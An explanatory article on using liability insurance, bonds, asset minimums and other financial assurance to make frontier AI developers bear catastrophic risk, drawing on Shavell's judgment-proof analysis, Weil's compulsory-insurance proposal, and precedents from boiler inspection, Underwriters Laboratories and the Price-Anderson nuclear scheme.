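# Bonds, Compulsory Insurance and Proof of Ability to Pay as Tools for Catastrophic AI Risk

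## Liability, insolvency and financial assurance

Financial assurance, also called financial responsibility, is any legal requirement to show, before or during an activity, that money will be available to pay for the harm or clean-up the activity may cause. Drivers meet such a requirement when they buy compulsory liability insurance. *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* (Boyd 2001) surveys the requirements that operators of landfills, oil tankers, mines and nuclear power plants must meet in the United States. Some legal scholars and insurers now want to extend the idea to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because an accident with such a model could cost more than its developer could pay.

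Ordinary liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it afterwards, which gives people a reason to be careful beforehand. But a defendant cannot lose more than it owns. A company worth $50 billion has the same reason to fear a judgment for $500 billion as one for $50 billion, since either would take everything it has. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court could award, which makes it indifferent to harm beyond the value of its assets. Some firms deliberately limit what a court could take. Boyd describes companies that avoid retaining earnings, move assets overseas, or sell up and dissolve before slow-acting pollution is discovered.

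### Negligence, strict liability and the firm that cannot pay

Courts apply two main rules to accidents. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law required, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes what happens under each rule when the firm's assets are worth less than the harm.

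A firm spends *x* on care. The probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises, and an accident causes harm *h*. The socially best level of care minimises *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, a firm with assets *y* instead minimises *x + p(x)·min(y, h)*, as Shavell (2005), *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, sets out. When *y* is smaller than *h*, the firm spends too little on care and takes up dangerous activities too readily, because it counts only part of the harm as a cost. The fewer assets it has, the less it spends on care, and below some level of wealth it may spend nothing.

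Negligence encourages care somewhat better than strict liability does when a firm could not pay for all the harm it might cause. A firm that meets the legal standard of care avoids liability under negligence, whereas under strict liability extra care only makes a payout less likely. A firm with moderate assets may therefore take proper care under negligence but not under strict liability. The drawback is that a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has too little reason to consider whether it should be in the business at all.

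### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer worth $50 billion runs a system with a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm, and that a precaution costing $1 billion a year would halve the chance. The precaution would cut expected harm from $5 billion a year to $2.5 billion, so society would gain $2.5 billion for $1 billion. But because the developer can lose at most $50 billion, its expected payment under strict liability would fall only from $0.5 billion a year to $0.25 billion. A developer that considered only its own finances would therefore decline to spend $1 billion to save $0.25 billion.

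If *F* is the money available to pay the claim, the precaution saves the developer 0.005 × *F* a year, which covers its $1 billion annual cost only when *F* reaches $200 billion. Under negligence, if courts treated the precaution as the legal standard, the threshold would be $100 billion, because a developer that complied would avoid the whole 1% risk of paying instead of half of it. A $50 billion company falls below both thresholds. It would also still run the system if the system earned $2 billion a year, because its own expected liability would be only $0.5 billion, while everyone else bore most of the $5 billion in expected harm.

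The developer will not buy insurance against this liability voluntarily. Shavell gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might owe $100,000. Seven-tenths of that person's premium for full cover would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on somebody else. For the developer, the share is nine-tenths. A risk-neutral firm will buy no cover, and even a risk-averse one will buy none if its assets are low enough.

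Now suppose the law requires the developer's own assets and insurance to total $500 billion, and an insurer will sell the cover at a price equal to the expected payout. If the insurer can see whether the developer has taken the precaution, it charges roughly half as much when the developer has. The premium plus the developer's own expected loss then comes to $5 billion a year without the precaution and $2.5 billion with it. The precaution now saves the developer exactly as much as it saves society, so the developer spends the $1 billion on it.

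If the insurer cannot see the precaution, the premium is about $4.5 billion whether or not the developer takes it. The developer then has about $45.5 billion left to lose, so the precaution saves it about $0.23 billion, slightly less than before it had insurance. This is a form of moral hazard, the loss of care that follows when someone else will pay for the harm. Shavell distinguishes it from the more familiar kind, in which the policy directly reduces what the policyholder would owe. A policy for the full $500 billion would also produce the familiar kind, because the developer would keep its remaining assets after the disaster and the precaution would save it nothing.

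Insurance still helps when the insurer cannot observe the developer's precautions. The developer must pay about $5 billion a year to cover the risk, so it will not run a system that earns only $2 billion a year.

The size of the policy matters as much as the insurer's ability to observe the developer's precautions. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the most cover that any one company can buy from commercial insurers at no more than $20 billion. If the developer has that much cover on top of its own $50 billion, and the insurer can observe its precautions perfectly, the precaution saves $0.35 billion a year, still well short of its cost. Compulsory insurance on that scale would compensate some victims but would not make this precaution worth buying.

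### Are frontier developers judgment-proof?

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, doubts that insolvency is the industry's main problem. He finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each with net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, could clearly survive a $20 billion liability, while several start-ups plausibly could not. He expects other pressures to distort conduct more, including the race for market share and rivals' ability to benefit from safety research they did not pay for. He thinks the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash against an accident. Shavell's model includes only the money a firm has today, but a company that expects enormous future profits has more than that to lose.

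Trout's start-up valuations are out of date. He put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion in 2025, and investors have since valued it at many times that. The increase weakens the case that the leading companies are judgment-proof for a $20 billion loss, but it does much less to show that they could pay for a $500 billion one. A court cannot simply seize a company's market value, because much of an AI company's value lies in its staff, its software and the profits investors expect, and the disaster behind the claim could destroy a good part of it. Trout chose $20 billion because insurers might cover it, so his test does not address larger losses, for which the judgment-proof problem is most severe.

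### Requiring assets, or requiring insurance

A legislature that accepts the diagnosis can demand that firms be rich enough to pay, or that they insure. Shavell compared the two.

A minimum-asset rule keeps out the firms with least to lose. In his model it does nothing to the conduct of those it lets in. Set the minimum at $100 billion in the example above, and the $50 billion developer must stop, while a $150 billion rival carries on without the precaution, which would save it only $0.75 billion. The rule also shuts out some firms that ought to operate. In the 1986 paper Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses are around $100,000. An owner willing to pay that $100,000 should be free to run the plant, and a demand for $2 million in assets may stop him. For this reason the best minimum in the model is always lower than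 the full harm. (Firms can raise capital to meet a threshold, which softens the objection and argues for a higher one.)

Under compulsory insurance, a firm needs only enough money to pay the premium. Shavell proves that when insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement always beats the best pure asset requirement, because it lets in more of the firms that should take part and makes them more careful. When insurers cannot observe care, either requirement may be better. He gives an example in which care makes no difference and insurance does better. An activity has a 10% chance of causing 100 of harm. A third of those who want to take part would gain 15 from it, and the rest would gain 5. Expected harm is 10, so only those who would gain 15 should take part. An asset minimum of 50 deters those who would gain 5, but it also bars anyone who would gain 15 but has less than 50. Compulsory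 cover of 100 brings each person's total expected cost to 10, so those who would gain 5 stay out, and anyone with 10 to spend can take part. But when the activity is worth doing and care matters a good deal, insurance from insurers who cannot observe care does harm, because people who would otherwise have had their own assets at stake become less careful.

Shavell modelled individuals, and his results change slightly for companies. A firm can borrow against future revenue to pay a premium, so requiring insurance is much less likely to shut out worthwhile activity. Full cover is then the right requirement if insurers can observe how much care the firm takes, but it may still backfire if they cannot. Shavell thinks such requirements tend to do more harm than good when the victims are the firm's own customers, since customers who know the risk will pay less for a dangerous product. The case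 for financial assurance is therefore strongest when the victims are not customers.

Shavell's model assumes that care affects the probability of an accident but not its size. Kim and Koh's *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* instead assumes that people control the size of the harm, and finds that it could be best to ban judgment-proof parties from the activity completely. Trout reads the two papers together as favouring asset rules where firms mainly control the probability of harm and insurance where they mainly control its size. An AI developer presumably has some control over both, so the theory does not settle which rule suits it.

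### The instruments

Laws that require financial assurance usually let the firm choose how to provide it. For hazardous-waste facilities, the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Liability requirements* set minimum cover of $1 million per sudden accident and $2 million a year. Operators can choose among very different arrangements: insurance, a letter of credit, a surety bond, a trust fund, a guarantee from a related company, a test of their own finances, or a combination of these. The regulator can change the required amount to fit the risk of the site.

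A **cash deposit** is money the firm hands over in advance. IMPEL's *A Practical Guidance on Financial Provision for Environmental Liabilities*, written for a network of European environmental regulators, defines it as money held by a third party, such as a bank, and legally secured for its purpose. Boyd advises that only the regulator should be able to claim it. The firm gets back whatever remains once it has met its obligations. Because the firm has already handed over the money, nobody has to monitor its credit, and the regulator need only judge whether it has met its obligations. The drawback is that the firm ties up capital it could have used elsewhere. A trust fund is similar, but the firm may pay in over several years, so the fund may be only partly funded when a claim arrives. The most extreme form of cash deposit is the assurance bond, which is set at the largest plausible harm.

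Under a **letter of credit**, a bank promises to pay the regulator on demand if the firm fails to meet its obligations. The bank keeps the money until then, sometimes requires collateral, and must be reimbursed by the firm for any payment. These letters usually run for a year and renew automatically. A well-drafted letter lets the regulator draw the money if the bank declines to renew and the firm finds no replacement. The bank monitors the firm as a lender would, to judge whether it can repay.

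Under a **surety bond**, a third party (the surety), usually an insurance company, promises to pay the regulator if the firm fails to meet its obligation, and the firm must then repay the surety. Some sureties may do the neglected work themselves instead of paying. Because the surety loses money only when the firm cannot repay, it prices the bond mainly on the firm's risk of bankruptcy. Boyd found typical rates of 1% to 3% of the bond's face value a year in the 1990s. A solvent firm must still pay for its own carelessness, so moral hazard is slight, but the surety has less reason than an insurer to study how dangerous the activity is. Bonds suit duties whose cost is known in advance, such as capping a landfill.

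**Insurance.** The insurer pays claims up to the policy limit, whether or not the firm is solvent. It holds the premiums and its own capital, and pays injured people once they have established their claims, in some schemes by suing the insurer directly. Of all these parties, the insurer has the most reason to investigate the danger. It can charge riskier firms more, leave part of each loss with the policyholder, inspect, or refuse cover. But the policy may exclude the losses the law meant to cover. It may also be a "claims-made" policy, which covers only claims that arrive while it is in force and so fails victims whose injuries surface years later. Boyd argues that regulators should dictate the policy wording.

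**Self-insurance** lets a firm meet the rule from its own balance sheet, usually by passing a test of net worth or credit rating. One version of the test in the Code of Federal Regulations requires a waste operator to have working capital and tangible net worth each at least six times the required cover, tangible net worth of at least $10 million, and enough of its assets in the United States. No one sets any money aside, so a claimant competes with the firm's other creditors. The only outsiders checking the firm's finances are the auditor and a regulator who may know little about corporate accounts, and the figures they check may be a year out of date. Boyd describes how litigation over breast implants took Dow Corning from an AA bond rating to bankruptcy between 1994 and 1995. The company then argued that filing for bankruptcy had improved its balance sheet for the purposes of the test,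 but Michigan's regulator rejected the argument. Failures of self-insurance in mining have cost more.

A **captive** is an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. Victims can claim on it as they would on any insurer, and it may set premiums by risk, but its money ultimately comes from the parent. Boyd considers captives sensible for managing a company's ordinary risks but a poor form of assurance, because a captive is weakest when its parent fails. US government auditors found that a significant part of one captive's assets was a debt owed by its parent, a large waste company. A mutual insurer, which many policyholders own together, is sturdier because one member's failure need not ruin the others.

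A **parent guarantee** is a parent company's promise to pay if its subsidiary does not. Under the US waste rule, the parent must pass the same financial test. If the subsidiary then fails to pay a court judgment or settlement, the parent must pay it, up to the required cover. The parent can watch the subsidiary more closely than any outsider could, and can give it orders. But the parent may get into financial trouble too, and again no one has set money aside.

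### Who has to persuade whom

Under ordinary liability, a developer can release a system without permission. Anyone harmed must then prove that the system caused the harm and, under negligence, that the developer was careless. An approval regime instead requires the developer to persuade an official before it proceeds. Financial assurance also requires the developer to make its case first, but to an insurer, surety or bank that will lose its own money if it judges badly. This is the main way financial assurance shifts the burden of proof. The regulator sets the amount and checks the paperwork, but need not assess each system.

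Some of these instruments also shift the burden of proof to the firm after harm occurs. A regulator that holds a deposit, or can draw on a letter of credit, may take the money at once, and the firm must then show that it did not owe it. Otherwise, the government would have to prove its claim and then collect payment. With insurance, the claimant must still prove the claim, but the party that would pay is solvent.

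Shavell saw merit in direct safety regulation too, because it can compel precautions even from a firm too poor for the threat of damages to deter. But officials must know which precautions to demand, and a firm that complies pays nothing for the harm that remains. An insurer pays for that harm and passes the cost on, but it needs much the same knowledge as officials do. If neither can tell a safe AI system from a dangerous one, leaving the decision to the insurer gives a party with money at stake a motive to look for the missing knowledge, but does not supply it. Shavell concluded that a combination of remedies would probably work best, since each is imperfect.

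The instrument a developer picks also affects how much persuading it must do. A bank or surety mostly needs to be convinced that the company is solvent. A company that insures itself has to satisfy only an accountant and a regulator who reads the accounts. Even an insurer cares about harm only up to the policy limit. On a $1 billion policy, the precaution in the worked example would lower expected claims by $5 million a year, and no insurer would press a client to spend $1 billion for that. A requirement to insure can also be too strict. If no insurer will sell the required cover, the developer cannot lawfully proceed, even though insurers may have refused only because they could not quantify the risk.

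## The case for compulsory liability insurance

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) makes the fullest argument for requiring developers to persuade an insurer to cover them. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants frontier developers to remain liable for all the harm they cause and to be legally required to insure against it. He opposes a rival plan, already the basis of several American bills, in which the government licenses private auditors and each developer chooses and pays one to certify its safety. He accepts that plan's premise that officials understand AI systems less well than the companies building them and that fixed rules soon go out of date. He objects that developers would pick their own auditors and that an auditor would lose too little by being wrong.

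### How the scheme would work

The government sets the minimum cover a developer must carry and checks that insurers are solvent and follow the usual rules of conduct. In an earlier version of the proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil suggested one requirement for training a system and another for deploying it. The first would rise with the dangerous capabilities the developer anticipated before training, and the second with those that tests had measured before deployment.

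The developer then has to find an insurer. The insurer's staff, or specialists they hire, examine the company and base the premium on what they can observe before any loss occurs. This includes the computing power used in training, the results of capability and safety tests, and how widely the developer deploys the model. The insurer charges more when it has little evidence. Weil calls this surcharge "a tax on opacity and misalignment", where misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. A developer can reduce the surcharge by making its systems easier to evaluate.

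The insurer can write safety rules into the policy contract and refuse to continue cover until the developer fixes a fault. It monitors the developer for as long as it might have to pay. Each policy covers the whole company and would normally last a year. Ordinary model updates would not affect it, but the insurer would reassess the risk if the developer began a new frontier training run, found capabilities beyond those already evaluated, or decided to publish a model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone run a copy). A developer that could not get an affordable policy would not be allowed to train or deploy the system. Weil thinks this would help most where a company's leaders underestimate the danger.

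Weil says compulsory insurance doesn't require officials to judge which models are safe. They would still need some view of the risk to decide how much cover to demand and which exclusions to allow. But these decisions are broader than the judgments needed to certify a particular model, and officials could make them for a whole class of developers at once.

### Insurance depends on liability

A liability policy pays what the policyholder owes. If a developer is not legally liable for the harm its system causes, its insurer owes nothing, and the premium will be low however dangerous the system is. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point in response to the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, which had implied that encouraging insurance could by itself make companies take account of harm to the public. They argued that even compulsory insurance would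 fail if companies escaped liability through gaps in the law, weak enforcement, or federal rules that override state ones. They also opposed "safe harbors", which protect a company from lawsuits if it meets a set standard. A company with that protection has little reason to take precautions the standard doesn't require.

The proposal therefore depends on the liability rule. Under American negligence law, as Weil describes it, a victim must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and declining to build the system does not count as one. That could be very hard when even the developer cannot predict how its system will behave. Weil would apply strict liability to some AI harms. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) combines that change with compulsory insurance for certain applications.

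Liability insurance also doesn't cover harms for which developers can't be held liable. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, gives the example of AI-generated misinformation during an election, which is unlikely to lead to a successful lawsuit. A developer would not be liable for publishing research that helped its rivals catch up and so pushed all of them to move faster, and governments that use AI are often immune from suit. Insurers have no reason to charge for these risks. Weil also worries that foreign developers with few local assets could ignore a court judgment. Compulsory insurance might work better than liability alone in that case, since a country could require proof of cover before allowing the developer to sell there.

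### Why an insurer might judge better than an auditor

An auditor that relies on developers for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and developers who can choose their auditor will look for a lenient one. Weil compares such auditors to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies issuing securities shopped around for favorable ratings, which pressured the agencies to relax their standards. Supporters of licensed auditors reply that the government could revoke the license of any auditor that is too lenient. Weil answers that this would take officials who could second-guess technical judgments and stand up to powerful companies, and that a government with such officials would have much less need for private auditors.

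The developer would choose and pay its insurer, as it would an auditor. But an auditor that approves a dangerous system keeps its fee, though it may damage its reputation or lose its license. An insurer that charges too little for the same system has to pay the claims, and one that charges too much loses the client. Weil therefore expects competition to make insurers more accurate, whereas it would make auditors more lenient. He sees no loss of expertise, because an insurer can employ the same specialists or hire an outside firm to do the assessment, and that firm would be working for a client that loses money if the assessment is wrong.

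### Electrical testing

Weil's main historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, the American organization whose safety mark appears on billions of products. In 1892 fire insurers considered refusing to cover the Chicago World's Fair, where builders had run untried electrical wiring close to flammable walls. According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the organization's authorized history, the fair's director responded by strengthening the fire department and water supply and adopting stricter inspections than he had planned. The insurers had a young engineer, William Merrill, examine the wiring, and then wrote the policies. Merrill founded the testing laboratory in 1894. The insurers improved safety by threatening to refuse cover, before anyone had made a claim, which is close to what Weil hopes AI insurers would do.

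The laboratory's later history fits his argument less well. Weil says it earned its authority in the decades when it answered to insurers, who paid for its mistakes. But some equipment manufacturers were among its backers from the start, and in 1917 it separated financially from the insurers and began to rely on manufacturers' fees. It issued 50 million safety labels a year in 1915 and 50 million a month in 1923. Those figures measure demand rather than rigor, but the laboratory does not seem to have been lenient. Around the time of the split, only about half the products submitted to it passed, and manufacturers had to pay whether or not theirs did.

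Weil's explanation is that people who buy a household appliance are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want a safety mark they can trust. Frontier AI differs because much of the harm would fall on people who are not customers. But insurers also remained closely involved after they stopped funding the laboratory. They received its results, and underwriters sat on the expert councils that reviewed its findings. A manager at an insurance company chaired the laboratory's board from 1921 to 1938. In the early 1920s, according to Wernick's *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*, aircraft owners needed the laboratory's airworthiness certificates to obtain insurance. A tester paid by manufacturers may therefore stay strict if insurers rely on its findings and help to supervise it.

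Insurers also look mainly for the losses they cover. The laboratory's first report found, correctly, that a type of asbestos paper would not burn, but fire insurers had little reason to ask whether asbestos caused lung disease. The laboratory and other fire-prevention experts helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools, and it later proved deadly to people who inhaled it.

### Boiler inspection

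Boiler inspection allows a more direct comparison between inspectors who bore losses and those who did not. In 1855 a group of steam users in Manchester formed an association that inspected its members' boilers but paid nothing if one exploded. According to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, dissatisfaction with this arrangement led to the founding of companies that sold inspection and insurance together. The association objected that insurance would make owners careless, but by 1864 it had lost so much business that it began to guarantee the boilers it inspected. Customers evidently preferred an inspector who shared the loss, although many may simply have wanted the compensation.

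British boiler owners often bought a token amount of cover, perhaps £100, to get a cheap inspection, and some insurers with so little at stake did not inspect. Only a fraction of Manchester's boiler users joined the association. Recorded deaths from explosions across Britain rose from 486 in the 1850s to 710 in the 1860s. Better recording and the spread of steam power account for some of the increase, but Bartrip finds that deaths grew faster than steam power between about 1840 and 1869. This history supports Weil's view that cover must be compulsory and substantial, but it is weak evidence that insurers can make an industry safe.

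In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began work in 1866. According to the company history published by Munich Re, its founders saw insurance as both an incentive to inspect and a guarantee of good inspection. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (c. 1916) reports that boiler insurers spent roughly half of their premium income on inspection. Inspectors found 178,992 defects in 1915, of which 22,077 were dangerous, and correcting them very likely prevented some explosions. Insurers also influenced design. A National Board timeline shows American boiler makers adopting Hartford's standards in 1889.

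Yet in 1880, fourteen years after Hartford's founding, 170 boilers exploded in the United States and killed 259 people, according to company records quoted in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. In 1905, an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58. ASME, the engineering society that wrote the American boiler code, treats that disaster as proof that the country needed boiler laws. Fitch noticed that explosions of locomotive boilers, most of which were uninsured, fell after a federal regulator began requiring design approval and inspection.

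States then gave insurers a formal role in boiler safety regulation. The California Department of Industrial Relations describes rules drafted in 1916 that accepted an insurer's inspection in place of the state's, provided for certifying the insurers' inspectors, and required reports of canceled policies. Missouri's present law also accepts inspection by either the state or an insurance company, Insurance Journal (2017) reported after a boiler exploded in St. Louis, which is exempt from the law. The boiler precedent supports using insurers as inspectors, but alongside public safety rules.

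### Car crash ratings

Weil's other example is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund. Its ratings include how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, who, like many potential victims of AI, did not choose the product. Nearly every state requires car owners to carry liability insurance, so insurers pay for many pedestrian injuries and have a reason to want accurate ratings.

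But drivers buy car insurance and the institute rates manufacturers, so insurers can publish an unflattering rating without offending the customer who pays the premium. Under Weil's proposal, the developer would be both the customer and the company being assessed. Car insurers can also check their judgments against a steady flow of accidents, while a frontier AI insurer would have far fewer accidents to learn from.

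### Cost, speed and competition

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues that state liability rules would put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Weil (2025) replies in *The Case for AI Liability* that insurance premiums would be proportionate to risk and that an industry raising tens of billions of dollars for computing power can afford them. He thinks a company that cannot pay the premium for a dangerous practice should change the practice. Osborne, who co-wrote *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* with Weil, adds that insurance can help smaller companies innovate, presumably because it replaces the threat of a ruinous claim with a predictable cost.

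That answers the complaint about premiums better than the complaint about assessment costs. Fitch found that inspecting a boiler cost more at a small plant than at a large one, because inspectors spent more time per boiler. A thorough AI evaluation would probably also be a greater burden for a small company. Weil would attach his requirement to a pending bill aimed at the largest developers, so it would not apply to most start-ups.

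Others doubt that insurers could keep up with a technology that changes every few months. Weil points out that commercial liability policies already cover a company's operations as a whole for a year at a time. In workers' compensation insurance, for example, the insurer estimates the payroll in advance and adjusts the premium at the end of the year. Releasing a model's weights is harder to insure, because nobody can recall the copies even if the insurer cancels the policy. The insurer would have to reassess the risk before the release, and the policy would have to cover claims that arrived years later.

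Competing insurers might also relax their standards, just as competing auditors might. Trout cites critics who have found insurers underpricing risk to win customers and encouraging clients to tick boxes or hide information. Weil replies that an insurer that underprices risk will lose money. This is persuasive when accidents are common. But if a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, an insurer that ignores it has about a 90% chance of getting through a decade without a claim, and could undercut more careful rivals throughout. Trout would prefer a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it covers. That would remove the pressure to undercut, but also the competition Weil relies on to keep prices accurate.

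### The limit of the claim

Weil limits his argument to what he calls the insurable layer, the range of losses that private capital can pay for. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and accepts that no private insurer could cover a loss that large. An insurer facing a very unlikely but extreme loss, known as a tail risk, is itself judgment-proof. Weil concedes that for such risks the insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor, and that its premium would be unlikely to reflect the risk.

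He therefore wants the law to make insurers disclose their risk assessments and to hold them liable for false ones, with public oversight of the dangers that premiums leave out. Insurers already file their rates and policy forms with state regulators, so disclosure would be familiar to them. The threat of liability is less reassuring, because an insurer bankrupted by a catastrophe could not pay damages for a false assessment. Someone would have to expose the error beforehand, which would probably take some of the technical expertise Weil hopes the government can do without. An insurer might also escape the penalty if its assessment was careless but honest.

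To address the losses themselves, Weil proposes shared liability among developers, government backstops and punitive damages for near misses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster happens.

Weil still expects ordinary insurance to reduce the chance of the worst outcomes, because many precautions, such as better security against model theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring, would prevent both modest and enormous losses. He points to a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which safeguards and containment failed in ways that could also matter in a far graver accident. But in the discussion of his 2024 proposal, Weil acknowledged that liability could lead companies to eliminate the small accidents that serve as warnings while doing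 little to prevent a catastrophe.

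## How the United States insures nuclear accidents

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to deal with nuclear accidents too large for private insurers to cover. The Act requires reactor owners to buy insurance, makes all of them share the cost of a large accident at any one plant, and caps the industry's total liability. Several proposals for AI liability borrow from it.

### Why Congress stepped in

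Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but insurers would cover no more than $60 million, and a bad accident could cost far more. Power companies and equipment makers told Congress that they would probably stay out unless a law limited their liability, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. Under the original Price-Anderson Act, the operator bought the $60 million policy and the federal government promised the next $500 million. The act capped victims' total claims against all parties at this $560 million, worth about $5 billion in 2019 money.

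In 1975 Congress began moving the government's share onto the industry. It made the owner of each large reactor liable for up to $5 million after an accident at any large reactor. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, the owners' combined maximum liability reached $400 million, private insurance supplied another $160 million, and the federal share for large reactors fell to zero. In 1988 Congress raised the owners' maximum liability to $63 million per reactor.

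### The two layers today

The first layer is ordinary insurance. NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the required coverage at $500 million per site, regardless of the number of reactors. The American Nuclear Society notes that the requirement rose from $450 million at the start of 2024. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool in which each member company takes a fixed share of every policy. Insurers pool the risk because there are too few reactors for any one company to spread it. The average premium for a single-reactor site was about $1.1 million in 2025. American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* describes the $500 million as a lifetime limit, so each payment reduces the coverage left for later accidents unless the pool agrees to restore it.

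The second layer is retrospective premiums, which owners pay only after an accident has used up the first layer. Each reactor's share is about $158 million. The NRC must adjust this amount for inflation at least every five years and last did so in 2023. If claims exceed both layers, owners owe a surcharge of up to 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor. In July 2025 the NRC counted 95 reactors in the scheme, one of them no longer operating. The two layers and the surcharge come to about $16.3 billion, which is the cap on the industry's liability for one accident.

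The $15 billion second layer is a promise by reactor owners to pay after an accident, and nobody holds the money in advance. If owners default, the insurers' pool will advance no more than $30 million after one accident. By 2004, limited liability companies owned enough reactors that GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a report by Congress's auditors, examined the risk of default. Parent companies are not automatically liable for these companies' debts. An accident could also reduce the owners' ability to pay. In 2021, 19 of the 31 American boiling-water reactors had the same basic reactor and containment designs as those that melted down at Fukushima in Japan. An accident at one of them might lead the NRC to close others, depriving their owners of income just as the premiums fell due.

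Small reactors are largely exempt from the second layer. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the example of a NuScale-designed plant with six 77-megawatt units. Because each unit is below the 100-megawatt threshold, the plant would need at most $74 million of insurance and would owe no retrospective premiums. The government would pay further claims up to a total of $560 million, the same figure as in 1957.

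### Whom victims can claim against

A reactor accident might involve a designer, a parts supplier, a maintenance firm and the operator. The Price-Anderson Act directs the cost to the operator, which is called channelling. The operator's insurance covers anyone else whom a court might hold liable, so victims can bring their claims to the operator without working out which company was to blame. Channelling also makes cover easier to sell. If every supplier bought its own policy, the same insurers could face several claims for one accident, so they would offer less to each customer. The drawback is that a supplier faces little risk of having to pay victims, even if its faulty valve causes a meltdown.

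Companies outside the industry do not always trust this protection. In 2026 Japanese lenders hesitated over a $40 billion project to build reactors in Tennessee and Alabama because they feared liability for a meltdown. American officials had assured them orally that they would owe nothing, but nobody had put the promise into legal terms, according to *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (nuclear-news, 2026), which reproduces a Financial Times report.

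In 1966, Congress made claims easier to win. If the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning a substantial release of radiation that has caused or will probably cause substantial damage off the site, the operator gives up most of its legal defenses. Claimants then need to prove only that the release caused their injury or damage and how much it cost them, not that anyone was careless. They have three years to sue from when they discover the harm and its cause.

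The NRC has never made such a declaration, even after Three Mile Island. Without one, most courts require claimants to show that the operator exposed them to more radiation than federal rules allow. Causation is hard to prove either way, because a cancer may appear decades after exposure and have many other possible causes.

### A $10 billion accident

If a release from one reactor did $10 billion of damage to the public, the insurers' pool would pay the first $500 million. The owners of the 95 reactors would pay the remaining $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor. But no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so full payment would take more than four years.

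| Year | Insurers' pool | Each reactor | All 95 reactors | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 million | $24.7 million | $2.35 billion | $2.85 billion |
| 2 | – | $24.7 million | $2.35 billion | $5.19 billion |
| 3 | – | $24.7 million | $2.35 billion | $7.54 billion |
| 4 | – | $24.7 million | $2.35 billion | $9.89 billion |
| 5 | – | $1.2 million | $0.11 billion | $10 billion |

Evacuees would get emergency payments at once. If a federal court decided that claims might exceed the $16.3 billion cap, total payments could not exceed 15% of the cap, about $2.4 billion, until the court approved a plan for dividing the money. The plan would have to reserve money for illnesses that had not yet appeared. The act also lets the NRC ask Congress to advance money that the annual limit would delay.

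The company whose reactor failed pays $100 million, or 1% of the harm, the same amount that every other owner pays per reactor. Another company with 20 reactors pays $2 billion, though it did nothing wrong. The second layer therefore raises money well but does little to penalize the careless operator, whose main financial loss is the plant itself.

If the damage were $30 billion, every owner would pay the full $165.9 million per reactor over about seven years. The industry would owe nothing more, leaving $13.7 billion of harm uncompensated. The president would then have to send Congress an estimate of the damage and a plan for "full and prompt compensation", with suggested sources of money. The act itself names no source, and Congress need not adopt the plan. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978, finding it a rational way to encourage private companies to build reactors.

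### The record since 1957

The largest test so far came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. After the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area, the insurers opened a claims office within 24 hours and advanced money for food, lodging and travel. They later replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families and settled a class action over economic losses. The insurers paid about $71 million in all, including $29 million for legal and other expenses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

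The accident released very little radiation, and the first layer of insurance covered all the claims. This showed that insurance under the act can pay modest sums quickly. No one has ever had to collect a retrospective premium or find out whether Congress would pay for damage above the cap.

The insurers have spent much of their money fighting claims. By the end of 2018, they had spent about $522 million on 243 alleged incidents, including some under policies the act does not require. About $371 million of that was expenses. Ten class actions cost $291 million to handle. Arceneaux and colleagues report that the insurers believe most of those suits had no legal basis. If they are right, the legal spending protected the fund from bad claims, but it is still expensive to decide who was harmed by low doses of radiation.

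Nuclear insurers raised their limit after Three Mile Island and again after the September 11 attacks, when other insurers were pulling back, but the limit has not grown in real terms. The $60 million they offered in 1957 was worth about $546 million in 2019 money, while the actual limit in 2019 was $450 million. Even after six decades without a catastrophic claim, insurers would not risk more on a single site, in real terms, than they had at the start. Nearly all the growth in private money came from requiring reactor owners to help pay for accidents at one another's reactors.

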